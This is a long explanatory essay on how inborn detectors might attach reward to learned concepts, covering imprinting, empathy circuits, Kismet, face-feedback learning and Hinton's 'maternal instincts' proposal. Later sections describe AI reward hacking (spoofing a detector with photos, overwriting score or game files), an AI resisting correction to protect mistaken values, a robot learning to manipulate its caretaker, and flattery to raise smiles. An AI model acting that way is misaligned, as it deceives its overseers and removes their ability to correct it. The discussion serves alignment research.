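He also considers whether a concept might always form in the same position relative to others, so that genes could specify how to find it from its neighbours. He answers that people blind from birth have a differently organised cortex, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they still care about other people. The face area in blind people weakens this answer but doesn't refute it, because that area contains a great many neurons and locating it would not locate a single concept. His argument seems strong for abstract ideas but less secure for faces.

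In the comments, one reader objected that genes could identify a concept by example. They might encode a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a reaction to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. The pictures would only have to indicate the concept roughly, without defining its boundaries. Turner agreed that this was possible in theory but thought that such schemes tend to fail in practice. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events in some such way was about 8%, and later lowered this to 3%.

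Another commenter pointed out that animals regulated hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts may become tied to those older systems automatically. For example, the sight of a threatening stranger with a weapon predicts the bodily changes of fear. Turner expected that some of this happens but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The objection may be less of a challenge to him than it looks, because genes would only supply the fear response that the concept learns to predict, without having to locate the concept itself. Byrnes's solution works the same way.

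The dispute is partly about words, since others might use "specification" for what Turner calls an indirect influence. One commenter proposed asking how much information a trait carries about a person's genome and how much about the environment. That question is answerable in principle, but the answer wouldn't reveal the mechanism. Among the Swedish twins described earlier, genetic differences accounted for nearly half of the variation in how long infants looked at faces. A gene that made a crude detector slightly stronger could produce such a result without access to the learned concept of a face.

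*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise the theory that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. A reader commenting on the essay guesses that it would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code to describe the inborn reward circuitry, but millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. The reader notes that humans have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons. This comparison makes it plausible that most wants are learned, but it doesn't show which of them the inborn circuitry influences.

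### Imprinting as an algorithm

Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, described earlier, is the simplest complete example of his solution. Written as an algorithm, it has four steps:

1. A fixed detector reads the image from the eyes and outputs y = 1 for anything roughly mother-like.
2. During a three-hour window, y is the label for a predictor, which reads the features x that the gosling's brain has learned and outputs a score, ŷ = w·x.
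3. When this window closes, the learning rate drops to zero, and the connection strengths w never change again.
4. From then on, the score drives a reward for being near the imprinted object, looking at it and planning to reach it.

Genes determine where the predictor's output goes, so fixed circuits can use that output even though learning determines what produces it. No part of the process has to search the gosling's brain for the concept of its mother.

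The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the only mother-like thing a gosling sees during the window is a boot, and each sighting closes half the gap between the predictor's score and 1.

| Sighting of the boot | Score before | Gap to 1 | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After n sightings the score is 1 − (½)ⁿ. If the window closes after three, the boot will score 0.875 for the rest of the gosling's life. The real mother scores only for the features she shares with the boot. If the boot has four equally important features and she has two of them, perhaps its size and movement, she scores 0.875 × ½, or about 0.44. The gosling gets twice as much reward from following the boot, even if the crude detector responds just as strongly to its mother.

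Normally, the same process attaches the gosling to its own mother. The predictor has learned from her particular features, so it would score another goose slightly lower, even though the detector can't distinguish the two.

A simpler design would omit the predictor and let the detector produce reward directly. The animal would then learn to value whatever preceded the reward. One of Turner's commenters distinguished this from using the detector to label a concept, and thought that both might occur. The two designs should behave differently once the detector stops responding. In the simpler design, if each unrewarded sighting halves the boot's value, it falls from 0.875 to 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11. With a frozen predictor, the boot keeps producing reward however long the detector goes without responding.

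The evidence from chicks fits some of Byrnes's steps better than others. Damaging IMHV removed what chicks had learned but not their general preference for hens, as we would expect if the predictor were in IMHV and the detector were elsewhere.

The permanent freeze fits the experiments poorly. Chicks imprinted on a box can transfer their preference to a stuffed fowl, attachments to artificial objects tend to fade, and thyroid hormone can reopen the imprinting period. Byrnes allows that the fixed detector might keep contributing to the reward. That would add a constant pull toward hens, but it wouldn't explain why a chick's preference changes after it spends time with one. A learning rate that falls to a low value and rises again under certain conditions would fit better than one that drops to zero permanently.

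The evidence for the last step is weak too. If the predictor created a new source of reward, imprinted chicks should work harder than other chicks to see their object, but Bateson and Reese found that imprinted chicks learned to press for it no faster than the others. Byrnes calls his ideas about imprinting speculation.

He applies a similar design to young children's fear of strangers, but leaves the learning window open. In his sketch, inborn detectors use sight, sound and smell to signal that an adult is present, and the child reacts with fear by default. A predictor that has learned to expect comfort from this adult can override that reaction. If a stranger stays for a while and plays, the fear subsides and the child's calm becomes the predictor's new training label, so the child is calmer at the start of the next visit. The detectors never learn, but the child's reaction comes to depend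 on who the adult is.

### Everything else in view

A detector's label arrives when many things are active in the brain at once. One reader objected to Byrnes that if a spider appears in a dark corner, the predictor should also learn to associate fear with the corner, the friend standing nearby and the fabric of one's shirt.

Byrnes first replied that fewer things are active at the same time than the objection assumes. He thinks attention moves about ten times a second, and the detector pulls it toward the spider before the predictor learns. The reader then imagined a spider landing on an old exercise bike, and argued that attention would be on the bike as well, yet nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes this way.

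Byrnes accepted that the bike gets tagged, but argued that the effect is usually too weak to notice. The predictor learns that exercise bikes in general, this particular bike, this basement and this lighting are each slight evidence of danger. The learning rule from the start of the report shows how that could work. If we ignore the spider itself and each of these four features gains a tenth of the error, each has a strength of 0.1 after one fright. The same bike in the same basement and light then scores 0.4, but a different bike in a sunny gym scores only 0.1. If spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places, the strength for bikes in general would grow to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Harmless encounters with bikes would reduce it again.

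This reply should work for faces if the predictor keeps learning. An infant sees the kitchen sometimes with a face in it and sometimes empty. The label is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the connection from the face strengthens over time and the one from the kitchen fades. The predictor could not separate faces from something that always came with them, such as hair, but that would seldom matter.

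The reply is less convincing for imprinting. The window lasts only three hours, which the gosling may spend in one nest, and after it closes, harmless encounters can't correct a mistake. Byrnes's sketch describes learning when the detector fires, but doesn't specify whether the predictor also learns when the detector doesn't fire. If it didn't, the gosling might become attached to the nest as well as to its mother. Directing the gosling's attention to its mother would reduce this problem, and her movement from place to place would help more.

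An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* used the Taylor Swift daydream described earlier to explain the role of attention. Byrnes removed it in May 2026 because he had described it poorly and partly incorrectly, but he still thinks the brain solves the problem this way.

### From detecting a person to reacting to feelings

Social motivation involves more than being drawn to people. Sympathy, envy and pride depend on what someone else seems to feel, which no simple detector of blobs or voices could register. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a way for fixed circuits to obtain that information.

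In Byrnes's account, the thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same cells as "my stomach is getting punched" because the concepts overlap. A predictor that has learned to expect a cringe from the thought about my stomach will therefore also respond, though more weakly, to the thought about his. Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It lasts a fraction of a second and needn't lead to kindness, since noticing that a rival is suffering can also be pleasant.

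Ordinary learning should destroy this response. When someone else takes the punch, the observer's own body has no reason to cringe, so the label is 0 and the predictor learns to ignore other people's punches. Byrnes's remedy is to let the predictor learn only while attention is on the observer's own body. In symbols, its learning rate is

η = η₀b,

where b is 1 during attention to one's own bodily feelings and 0 otherwise. The predictor thus learns what stress or pain feels like from real examples. At other times it still responds but doesn't change.

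The circuit also needs a signal indicating whose feeling the predictor's output represents. Byrnes called this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag until April 2026, when he renamed it the *social attention reflex*. He proposes that sight, sound, touch and smell can all trigger it, and that thinking of an absent person can too, because another predictor learns to anticipate the reflex.

Suppose the reflex fires at the sight of a woman called Zoe. Attention turns to her and, for a moment, away from the observer's own body. The observer's concepts of feelings are then free to settle on whatever fits what he knows about Zoe. If she looks stressed, the concept of stress becomes active and the predictor responds. A gate lets this response through only while the reflex is on, so the fixed circuits receive

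s = cŷ,

where c is 1 during the reflex and 0 otherwise. They now have a signal that a person seems stressed, although they contain nothing that could recognise Zoe or her expression.

Byrnes then uses this signal to explain compassion and spite. Let s run from −1 for apparent displeasure to +1 for pleasure, let f be positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and let k be how much is at stake in the encounter. His diagrams amount roughly to a reward of

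R = kfs.

A friend's distress is then unpleasant, while an enemy's is satisfying. The same circuit would make people want approval. It responds most when someone makes eye contact with the observer or calls out to him, which is usually when that person is thinking about him. The circuit therefore rewards the observer mainly when other people are pleased with him.

Each part is possible, but together they require a lot of precisely timed machinery. Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his account. He is sure of the inborn detectors and the predictors and fairly comfortable with the gating, but he considers the circuit for compassion and spite much more speculative.

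The link between a seen expression and a felt emotion also needs more explanation. When a reader questioned it, Byrnes suggested that people notice themselves smiling when they feel pleasure, and so connect the two. But infants rarely see their own smiles, and feeling their faces move doesn't tell them what a smile looks like. The earlier evidence that newborns match other people's expressions to their own has largely been discredited. Infants might instead learn the connection from carers who smile when the infant is happy. That would work in Byrnes's scheme, but it would make a child's early sympathy depend on how carers respond to the child.

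A rival explanation is that people have inborn detectors for particular expressions. Byrnes doubts this because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is evidence that seeing expressions isn't necessary, though voices could supply similar cues. Newborns become distressed at another newborn's cry long before they could have learned much about feelings, so at least this reaction to apparent distress probably doesn't need the circuit Byrnes proposes.

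Animal experiments don't settle the matter either. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose a route that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats they were friendly toward. He concedes that the rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. To distinguish the explanations, an experimenter could teach a rat that a new, arbitrary signal means its companion is in pain. Byrnes's circuit could respond to the signal if the rat had learned what it meant, but an inborn squeak detector wouldn't.

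### Choosing a concept by correlation

Jacob Cannell, another of Turner's commenters, thinks evolution solved the problem many times by a method he calls *proxy matching*. A simple inborn circuit, the proxy, responds to something that usually accompanies the target. In imprinting, the proxy might respond to any large, persistent, moving thing nearby. The brain finds the learned circuit whose activity best matches the proxy's, and that circuit gradually takes over from the proxy.

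The method only has to pick the right concept from those the young animal has at the time. We can measure the match between a detector D and a concept C by their correlation,

ρ = [P(C and D) − P(C)P(D)] / √(P(C)[1 − P(C)]P(D)[1 − P(D)]).

The detector in the earlier worked example fires at 70% of faces and 10% of other things, and a fifth of the infant's looks land on faces. Suppose the infant has also learned to recognise its mother's face, which makes up 44% of the faces it sees, and to notice when an adult is nearby. An adult is nearby during half of all its looks, including every look at a face.

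| Learned concept | Correlation with the detector |
|---|---|
| Faces in general | 0.58 |
| The mother's face | 0.36 |
| An adult nearby | 0.29 |

The concept of faces in general has the highest correlation by a wide margin, although the detector misses almost a third of faces. These figures are again illustrative. The method also has a weakness, because a concept that covered exactly what triggers the detector, including wall sockets, would have a correlation of 1. In a later exchange with Byrnes, Cannell acknowledged that using the proxy as a training label is probably not enough, and that the brain also needs strong prior assumptions about what kind of concept to look for.

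Turner doubted that this reliably locates learned concepts. Cannell replied that it is reliable only if the early environment is normal, and that his theory predicts failures such as a chick attaching to a human or a glider. Turner's doubt is more convincing for abstract concepts. He said he got stuck whenever he tried to think of a proxy that would single out the concept of being cheated. Another commenter suggested that genes could mark family members by storing the face a child sees most, or the faces of people who smell familiar. Turner agreed that genes could do this, but not that it would find the concept of family.

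Cannell extends the method to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy. He suggests that sexual attraction begins with a crude detector of the human form, to which other detectors add more specific cues. Jealousy would build on attraction, with signs such as smiling and touch indicating that the desired person is interested in someone else. For empathy, he relies on inborn detectors of expressions and tone of voice, while Byrnes relies more on the overlap between one's own feelings and those of others. Cannell's proposals are only a few sentences long, and he doesn't work out the circuits.

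Cannell and Byrnes agree on the basic mechanism, and both think the amygdala is a good candidate for storing the learned match. Cannell expects the learned concept to replace the detector because the concept does the job better, whereas in Byrnes's account of human social instincts, the detector keeps triggering the attention reflex throughout life. Adults still turn their eyes to face-like patterns very quickly, which suggests that something like the original detector survives. That favours Byrnes on this point, but a surviving detector could direct the eyes while no longer affecting reward.

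### Inborn teachers in other animals

In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone approvingly presents Byrnes's ideas, which resemble his own earlier theory of inborn training signals. He describes the brain as a learning subsystem and a *steering subsystem*, the mostly fixed circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem that determine what the learning subsystem should learn and when. The predictors, which Byrnes calls *Thought Assessors*, connect the two. Marblestone reports that there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting a different inborn reaction, such as goosebumps, crying or flight.

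Byrnes's main example is laughter. He believes that circuits in the hypothalamus make an animal laugh when it detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play fighting. A predictor that learns to anticipate laughter could come to respond to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including jokes. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats, but the extension to jokes is still a hypothesis.

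Songbirds provide better evidence that a brain can attach reward to something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. Genes can't have specified one particular tutor's song, so the reward must depend on a learned memory. It also changes with the social situation, because the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. But songbirds have brain regions specialised for song, so genes may be able to direct the reward circuits to roughly the right place. That would be harder for concepts scattered unpredictably through a general-purpose cortex.

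Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a brain structure used for learning. That fits the idea of many separate teaching signals, though it doesn't show that any of them is social. Marblestone also cites a 2023 finding that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. These areas seem to have evolved more variety than the cortex, but they also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so we can't tell how much of the variety is related to teaching.

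Catherine Dulac's laboratory found more specific evidence in mice, where it identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after a reunion. Such a circuit could make a companion's presence rewarding, but the experiments the Asterisk essay describes don't show how a learned concept of a companion would activate it. Marblestone says neither the biology nor the algorithms behind Byrnes's theory are fully worked out, and he thinks testing them would take large brain-mapping projects.

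Marblestone also describes the superior colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that gives the steering subsystem its own view of the world. In adult macaques, though, its face signal seems to depend on V1, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem. A fixed circuit might still be able to use V1's output, because V1 preserves the layout of the retina and reliably develops edge detectors. Genetically specified wiring would then depend on learned features whose positions are predictable. Byrnes's scheme could still work, but the boundary between what genes can and can't access would be less sharp than either he or Turner suggests.

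Byrnes once listed reverse-engineering the colliculus as a research problem he hoped others would take up. He deleted it in September 2026, explaining that working out what he still didn't understand about the colliculus was unlikely to help with AI safety, which leaves the biological question open.

He has suggested looking for the social attention reflex by finding an inborn face detector, tracing where its output goes and studying the receiving cells one group at a time. In zebrafish, researchers have already traced the output of a detector of fish-like motion to parts of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. The next step would be to teach an animal that a neutral sound means a companion is about to appear, then record from the same hypothalamic cells. If the cells began to respond to the sound alone, a learned cue would have become able to activate an inborn social circuit.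 If the detector supplies the label for this learning, silencing it during training should prevent the change.

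## Social cues used as rewards in machines

In the late 1990s the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and her colleagues at MIT built Kismet, a robot head with cameras for eyes and movable features that could look happy, sad or afraid. Breazeal (1998), in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*, modelled its interactions with people on those between an infant and its carer. A built-in number, the *social drive*, tracked how much company the robot was getting. If nobody was there, the number drifted toward an extreme that Breazeal labelled "lonely". Face-to-face play moved it back into a comfortable range, but a person who moved too much or came too close to the camera could push it past the other end of that range. Outside the range the robot looked distressed, which was a cue for the person to do something different.

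In the first tests the robot couldn't see anyone. The person moved sliders on a computer screen to supply the input that the cameras would later provide. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, describe a version with a working face detector, which found faces seen from the front at up to about six feet. Two more detectors picked out movement and strong colours. The program gave each point p in the picture a score,

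a(p) = w₁·face(p) + w₂·motion(p) + w₃·colour(p) + h(p),

and moved the eyes to the point with the highest one. The last term, h, represents habituation, the loss of interest in something that hasn't changed for a while. When the robot was short of company, the program could raise w₁ so that faces drew its gaze more strongly. Anything that moved and had a face counted as a person and satisfied the social drive.

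In one recorded session of about two minutes, Kismet began by looking sad and moving its eyes around. After about ten seconds it found the carer's face, wiggled its ears in greeting and started to play. When the carer moved out of view at 28 seconds, the robot looked sad again and searched until the carer came back at 42 seconds. This sequence came from the robot's drives and detectors interacting with what the person did, and nobody had programmed it. Breazeal and Scassellati compare it to the phases of play between three-month-olds and their carers.

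A crude face detector can therefore organise behaviour that looks social, but Kismet had no learned concept of a person for the drive to attach to. A photograph waved in front of the cameras would probably have satisfied the drive. Breazeal left learning for later work, and described the goal as a robot that would learn to "manipulate the caretaker" into satisfying its drives, much as a crying infant does. A robot head that can only make facial expressions will do little harm this way, but a machine with more ways to influence people might do a lot.

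### Learning from people's faces

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, trained a drawing program on the expressions of people looking at its drawings. The program turns a list of 128 numbers, z, into a sketch of something such as a cat or a crab. Twenty-eight people looked at 334 sketches while their webcams filmed them, and face-reading software measured how amused, contented, sad or focused they looked compared with their own average. One network learned to predict these reactions from z. Another learned to change z into a new list, z′, with a better predicted reaction. If D(z′) is the predicted score, training reduced

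−log D(z′),

which falls as the score rises.

New viewers looked significantly more amused and less sad when viewing the retrained program's sketches than when viewing the original's. When other people chose between pairs of sketches, they preferred the retrained program's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. The retrained program's cats had bigger, smiling faces with whiskers.

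Viewers' smiles were a very noisy signal. People smiled at the idea of a computer making drawings and at their own faces on the webcam, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Learning probably worked anyway because such smiles were about equally likely whatever the sketch, so they averaged out. Jaques and colleagues argue that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. Their experiment doesn't test this, because a drawing program can affect its viewers only through its drawings.

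In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but the researchers told them only that they were recording reactions for research. A network learned to guess from a person's face and head movements which of the three events had just happened.

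The researchers next asked whether a program that didn't know the points could work out their order from people's faces. It started with every possible ranking m of the three objects equally likely. After each event q and reaction x, it updated these probabilities by

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m).

If people looked pleased when the taxi hit a parked car, for example, rankings with parked cars at the top would become more likely. Ten new people each watched a taxi drive using this method. Nine of the taxis scored better than one driving at random, and seven ended with the highest probability on a ranking that led to the best behaviour.

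The network also helped to rank eight attempts by a robot arm to sort rubbish, a task it had never trained on. Its ranking agreed fairly well with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.70, where guessing would average 0). But the participants sat in a quiet room with nothing else to react to. The six researchers had themselves tried to rank the taxi's rewards from the recordings, and only one did significantly better than chance. As Cui and colleagues point out, a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

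Jaques's program was designed to increase the predicted smile itself, while Cui's used the face as evidence of what the person wanted. Making the observer smile in some other way would not have increased the taxi's reward, because its possible rewards were all for passengers, roadblocks and cars. Cui's approach is safer, but it works only if the designers can list in advance what the person might care about.

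### Which concept gets the reward

These systems are now outdated, and language models present different problems. A language model receives only text, so it has no retina for a fixed detector to read. But the text arrives as tokens, which are items from a list that developers fix before training, so a simple program could read the same tokens and respond to phrases such as "thank you". Words are poor evidence that a person is present, because the same words appear in novels and in messages from other programs. For better evidence, developers can connect a camera or microphone and attach a fixed detector to it.

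Developers can also train the network first and then use labelled examples to find its concept of a person, which genes cannot do. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they trained the last layer of a network to pick out faces. A crude detector is therefore less necessary for a machine than for a gosling. It would be most useful in a system that keeps learning where nobody can label what it encounters.

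A model that has already learned from huge amounts of text has many concepts related to people, and the detector may pick the wrong one. Suppose a camera shows a person 20% of the time and a mere picture of a person another 5% of the time. The detector fires 70% of the time in both cases and never otherwise. The correlation formula used earlier for an infant's concepts then gives these illustrative results:

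| Concept the learner already has | Correlation with the detector |
|---|---|
| A person is present | 0.69 |
| Something looks like a person | 0.80 |
| The detector is firing | 1 |

If trainers marked the pictures as false alarms, the labels' correlation with a person being present would rise to 0.81, and their correlation with something that looks like a person would fall to 0.70. But the concept of "what the trainers will mark as a person" would match the labels perfectly. An infant can't mistakenly learn that concept instead of the concept of a person, because it has no concept of its own detector or of anyone labelling its experience, but a model that has read about machine learning might have both.

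One reply is to use the detector early, before the learner has such concepts. Marblestone and colleagues suggest a similar order for the brain, where signals related to social reward take effect only after an area has learned to detect faces. A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* proposes a longer sequence, in which the infant first learns about voices and eyes, then agents in general, then members of its group, and only then Rita, with an inborn reaction attached at each stage. But the main advantage of current models is that they already have rich concepts when developers begin to shape their behaviour, and starting early gives that up.

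### Satisfying the detector without the person

A program that is rewarded whenever a detector fires can earn reward by triggering the detector, whether or not a person is present. A capable program might hold a photograph in front of the camera, replay a recording or change the file that stores the score. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, mentions a study in which AI programs cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files.

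Byrnes's design partly addresses the problem of a learner getting reward from pictures of people. The detector only trains a predictor, and the predictor's output becomes the reward. If the predictor responds to the learner's belief that a person is present, a learner that knows it is looking at a photograph gets no reward. This works only if the predictor has learned to respond to the right concept. A learner that understood its own workings might also tamper with the predictor, or get reward just by thinking about people. Using several detectors for sight, sound and conversation would make cheating harder, but the learner would still have an incentive to cheat.

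### Predictors that freeze and predictors that drift

If a predictor stops learning, the concepts it relies on may still change. Suppose it adds 0.5 for each of two features that together mean a person is present. If further training makes one of those features also respond to cartoon characters, every cartoon character will score 0.5, even though the predictor hasn't changed. One of Byrnes's readers raised this as a particular worry for an AI that learns fast.

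The same reader wanted the predictor to keep learning, as a parent's predictor must to recognise a child who is growing. Byrnes replied that there may be no independent source of truth for it to learn from. A predictor could train itself to be certain whenever it is more than 95% confident that it sees the mother. It might then keep recognising her, or it might gradually learn to respond to odd patterns in noise. He wasn't sure that changing concepts would be a serious problem for brains, and suggested that an older goose might switch to a different mechanism, such as a desire to be with familiar geese.

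Machines have one advantage, because people can supply new labels. Developers usually keep a language model's connections fixed while the public uses it, so they could check the predictor against these labels each time they retrain the model. If a system learned continuously, they would have no such pause in which to check it. Checking also becomes less reliable if the system understands a situation better than the people who label it.

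### Why wanting a smile is not concern

Even a perfect person detector would reward only a person's presence. A machine that wanted people near it might help them, but it might also lock the door. Rewarding smiles has a similar flaw. Let B be the part of someone's smiling that comes from real benefit and M the part that comes from anything else, such as flattery or a joke. The machine's reward is then

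S = B + M,

and it will increase whichever part is easier. A drawing program can't do much harm this way, but a system that talks to people all day has many ways to increase M.

The further mechanism Byrnes proposes starts from the transient empathetic simulation described earlier. This simulation can lead to spite as easily as to sympathy, so he distinguishes it from ordinary empathy, which lasts longer. If the simulation is strong and lasts long enough, he suggests, the brainstem and hypothalamus respond to it as the observer's own state. The observer then feels bad because the other person does, and wants to help.

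Byrnes describes ordinary empathy as inevitably leading to concern, but he also notes that people with compassion fatigue shut the sufferer out. Like an adult who walks away from a crying infant, they stop feeling bad without helping. A machine would therefore need both a signal that someone is suffering and a reason to prefer helping them over ignoring them.

It would also need feelings of its own, or something that works like them. A language model has no stomach, so it has no inborn cringe that could become attached to the idea of being punched there. Designers could add internal quantities that work like feelings. Kismet had a crude version of pain, in which a blinding light or a very loud noise raised its levels of "anger" and "sadness". But nothing connected those levels to anyone else's pain, and making that connection is the hard part. Designers also wouldn't want to copy every human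 social instinct. Byrnes's main example is the drive to feel liked and admired, and he says he doesn't necessarily want an AI to seek status.

### Hinton's call for maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI. Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his argument that any clever AI will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, and that people won't be able to keep a much more intelligent system submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He admitted that it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically.

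Hinton developed the comparison further at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said a baby's cry can steer its mother because instinct pushes her to respond. A mother may wish she could sleep through the crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton thinks we should design AI so that, even if it could rewrite its own code, it wouldn't want to remove its concern for people.

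This argument is sound if the AI already cares about people, since it could foresee that removing its concern would harm them. But the same reasoning would lead an AI that mistakenly valued smiles to resist correction, because it could foresee that changing its values would lead to fewer smiles.

The cry is the least reliable part of the comparison, because the same sound can lead one listener to approach and another to leave or attack. An AI with only a cry detector therefore wouldn't necessarily be motherly. Hinton's other remarks suggest choosing better training text instead. El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* reports his view that developers must cultivate kindness from the start and can't assume it will follow from intelligence. He asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. Better text might well make a model kinder, but this method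 involves no inborn detector, and a model can learn what kindness looks like without valuing it.

Some critics reject Hinton's goal. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that this was "the wrong way to frame it", and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is serious because mothers often overrule their babies for the babies' own good. A baby can get its mother's attention by crying, but has no say in decisions such as where the family lives. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI to trying to instil human values.

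Other critics doubt the science behind the proposal. Qubit's *Az AI keresztapja szerint anyai ösztönökkel kellene ellátnunk az AI-t* (2025) relays an objection from the website Futurism that maternal instinct is a disputed idea, since many mothers don't bond with a newborn at once and the bond often takes time to learn. Slow bonding is evidence against an instinct that appears fully formed when the baby is born, but it is compatible with a crude inborn sensitivity that experience builds on, which is closer to what the experiments on mice suggest. Hinton also mentioned social pressure as well as instinct.

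The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to Hinton calling AI systems beings. Glavcom's *Хрещений батько ШІ попередив про появу розумніших за людину істот* reports Marcus's reply that language models only imitate the language of real beings by predicting the next word. If he is right, a language model may have nothing like a mother's feelings. But it could still protect or harm people, so we would need to know what training leads it to pursue.

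Hinton later told an audience in Toronto that AIs should care more about people than about themselves. He said only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* still described the proposal as theoretical, with no reliable way to carry it out.

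### An experiment with and without a detector

Researchers could test the central claim on small artificial learners in a simulated world with people, moving toys and pictures of faces. Every learner would start with the same network and watch the same recorded scenes, so none would see more faces than the others. Food and other rewards would come equally often from people and from machines, because otherwise the learners might come to value people for what they provide.

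In one group of learners, a crude face detector would label the early scenes, and these labels would train a predictor. A second group would get the same number of labels at random moments. To test whether timing matters, a third group would get the detector's labels only after learning about people, pictures and cameras. The researchers would then remove the detector, freeze each predictor and use its output as the learner's only reward while the learner moved about and discovered what each lever did.

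The choices below would help to separate what the learners had come to value.

| Choice | If it values the sight of a face | If it values a person's presence | If it cares how the person fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of a face, or a person whose face is hidden | The picture | The person | The person |
| Keep a person in view, or let them leave to get something they need | Keep them | Keep them | Let them leave |
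| Silence a cry for help, or send help while the cry continues | No preference | No preference | Send help |

If the comparison group chose the picture half the time and the early-detector group chose it 70% of the time, researchers would need about 90 learners in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They couldn't feasibly rear that many monkeys without letting them see faces, but a small program is easy to copy. They could then train all the learners on unrelated tasks and repeat the choices, with some predictors frozen and others still learning, to measure how far each kind drifts.

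If the early group chose no differently from the comparison group, the detector would have had no lasting effect on what the learners valued socially. If they preferred the picture, they would have learned the detector's crude criteria for a person. If they worked to reach a person whose face they couldn't see, the detector would have attached reward to a richer concept than anything it could recognise. A face detector alone probably wouldn't lead them to send help, so another group could also have Byrnes's empathy circuit, to test whether adding it would.
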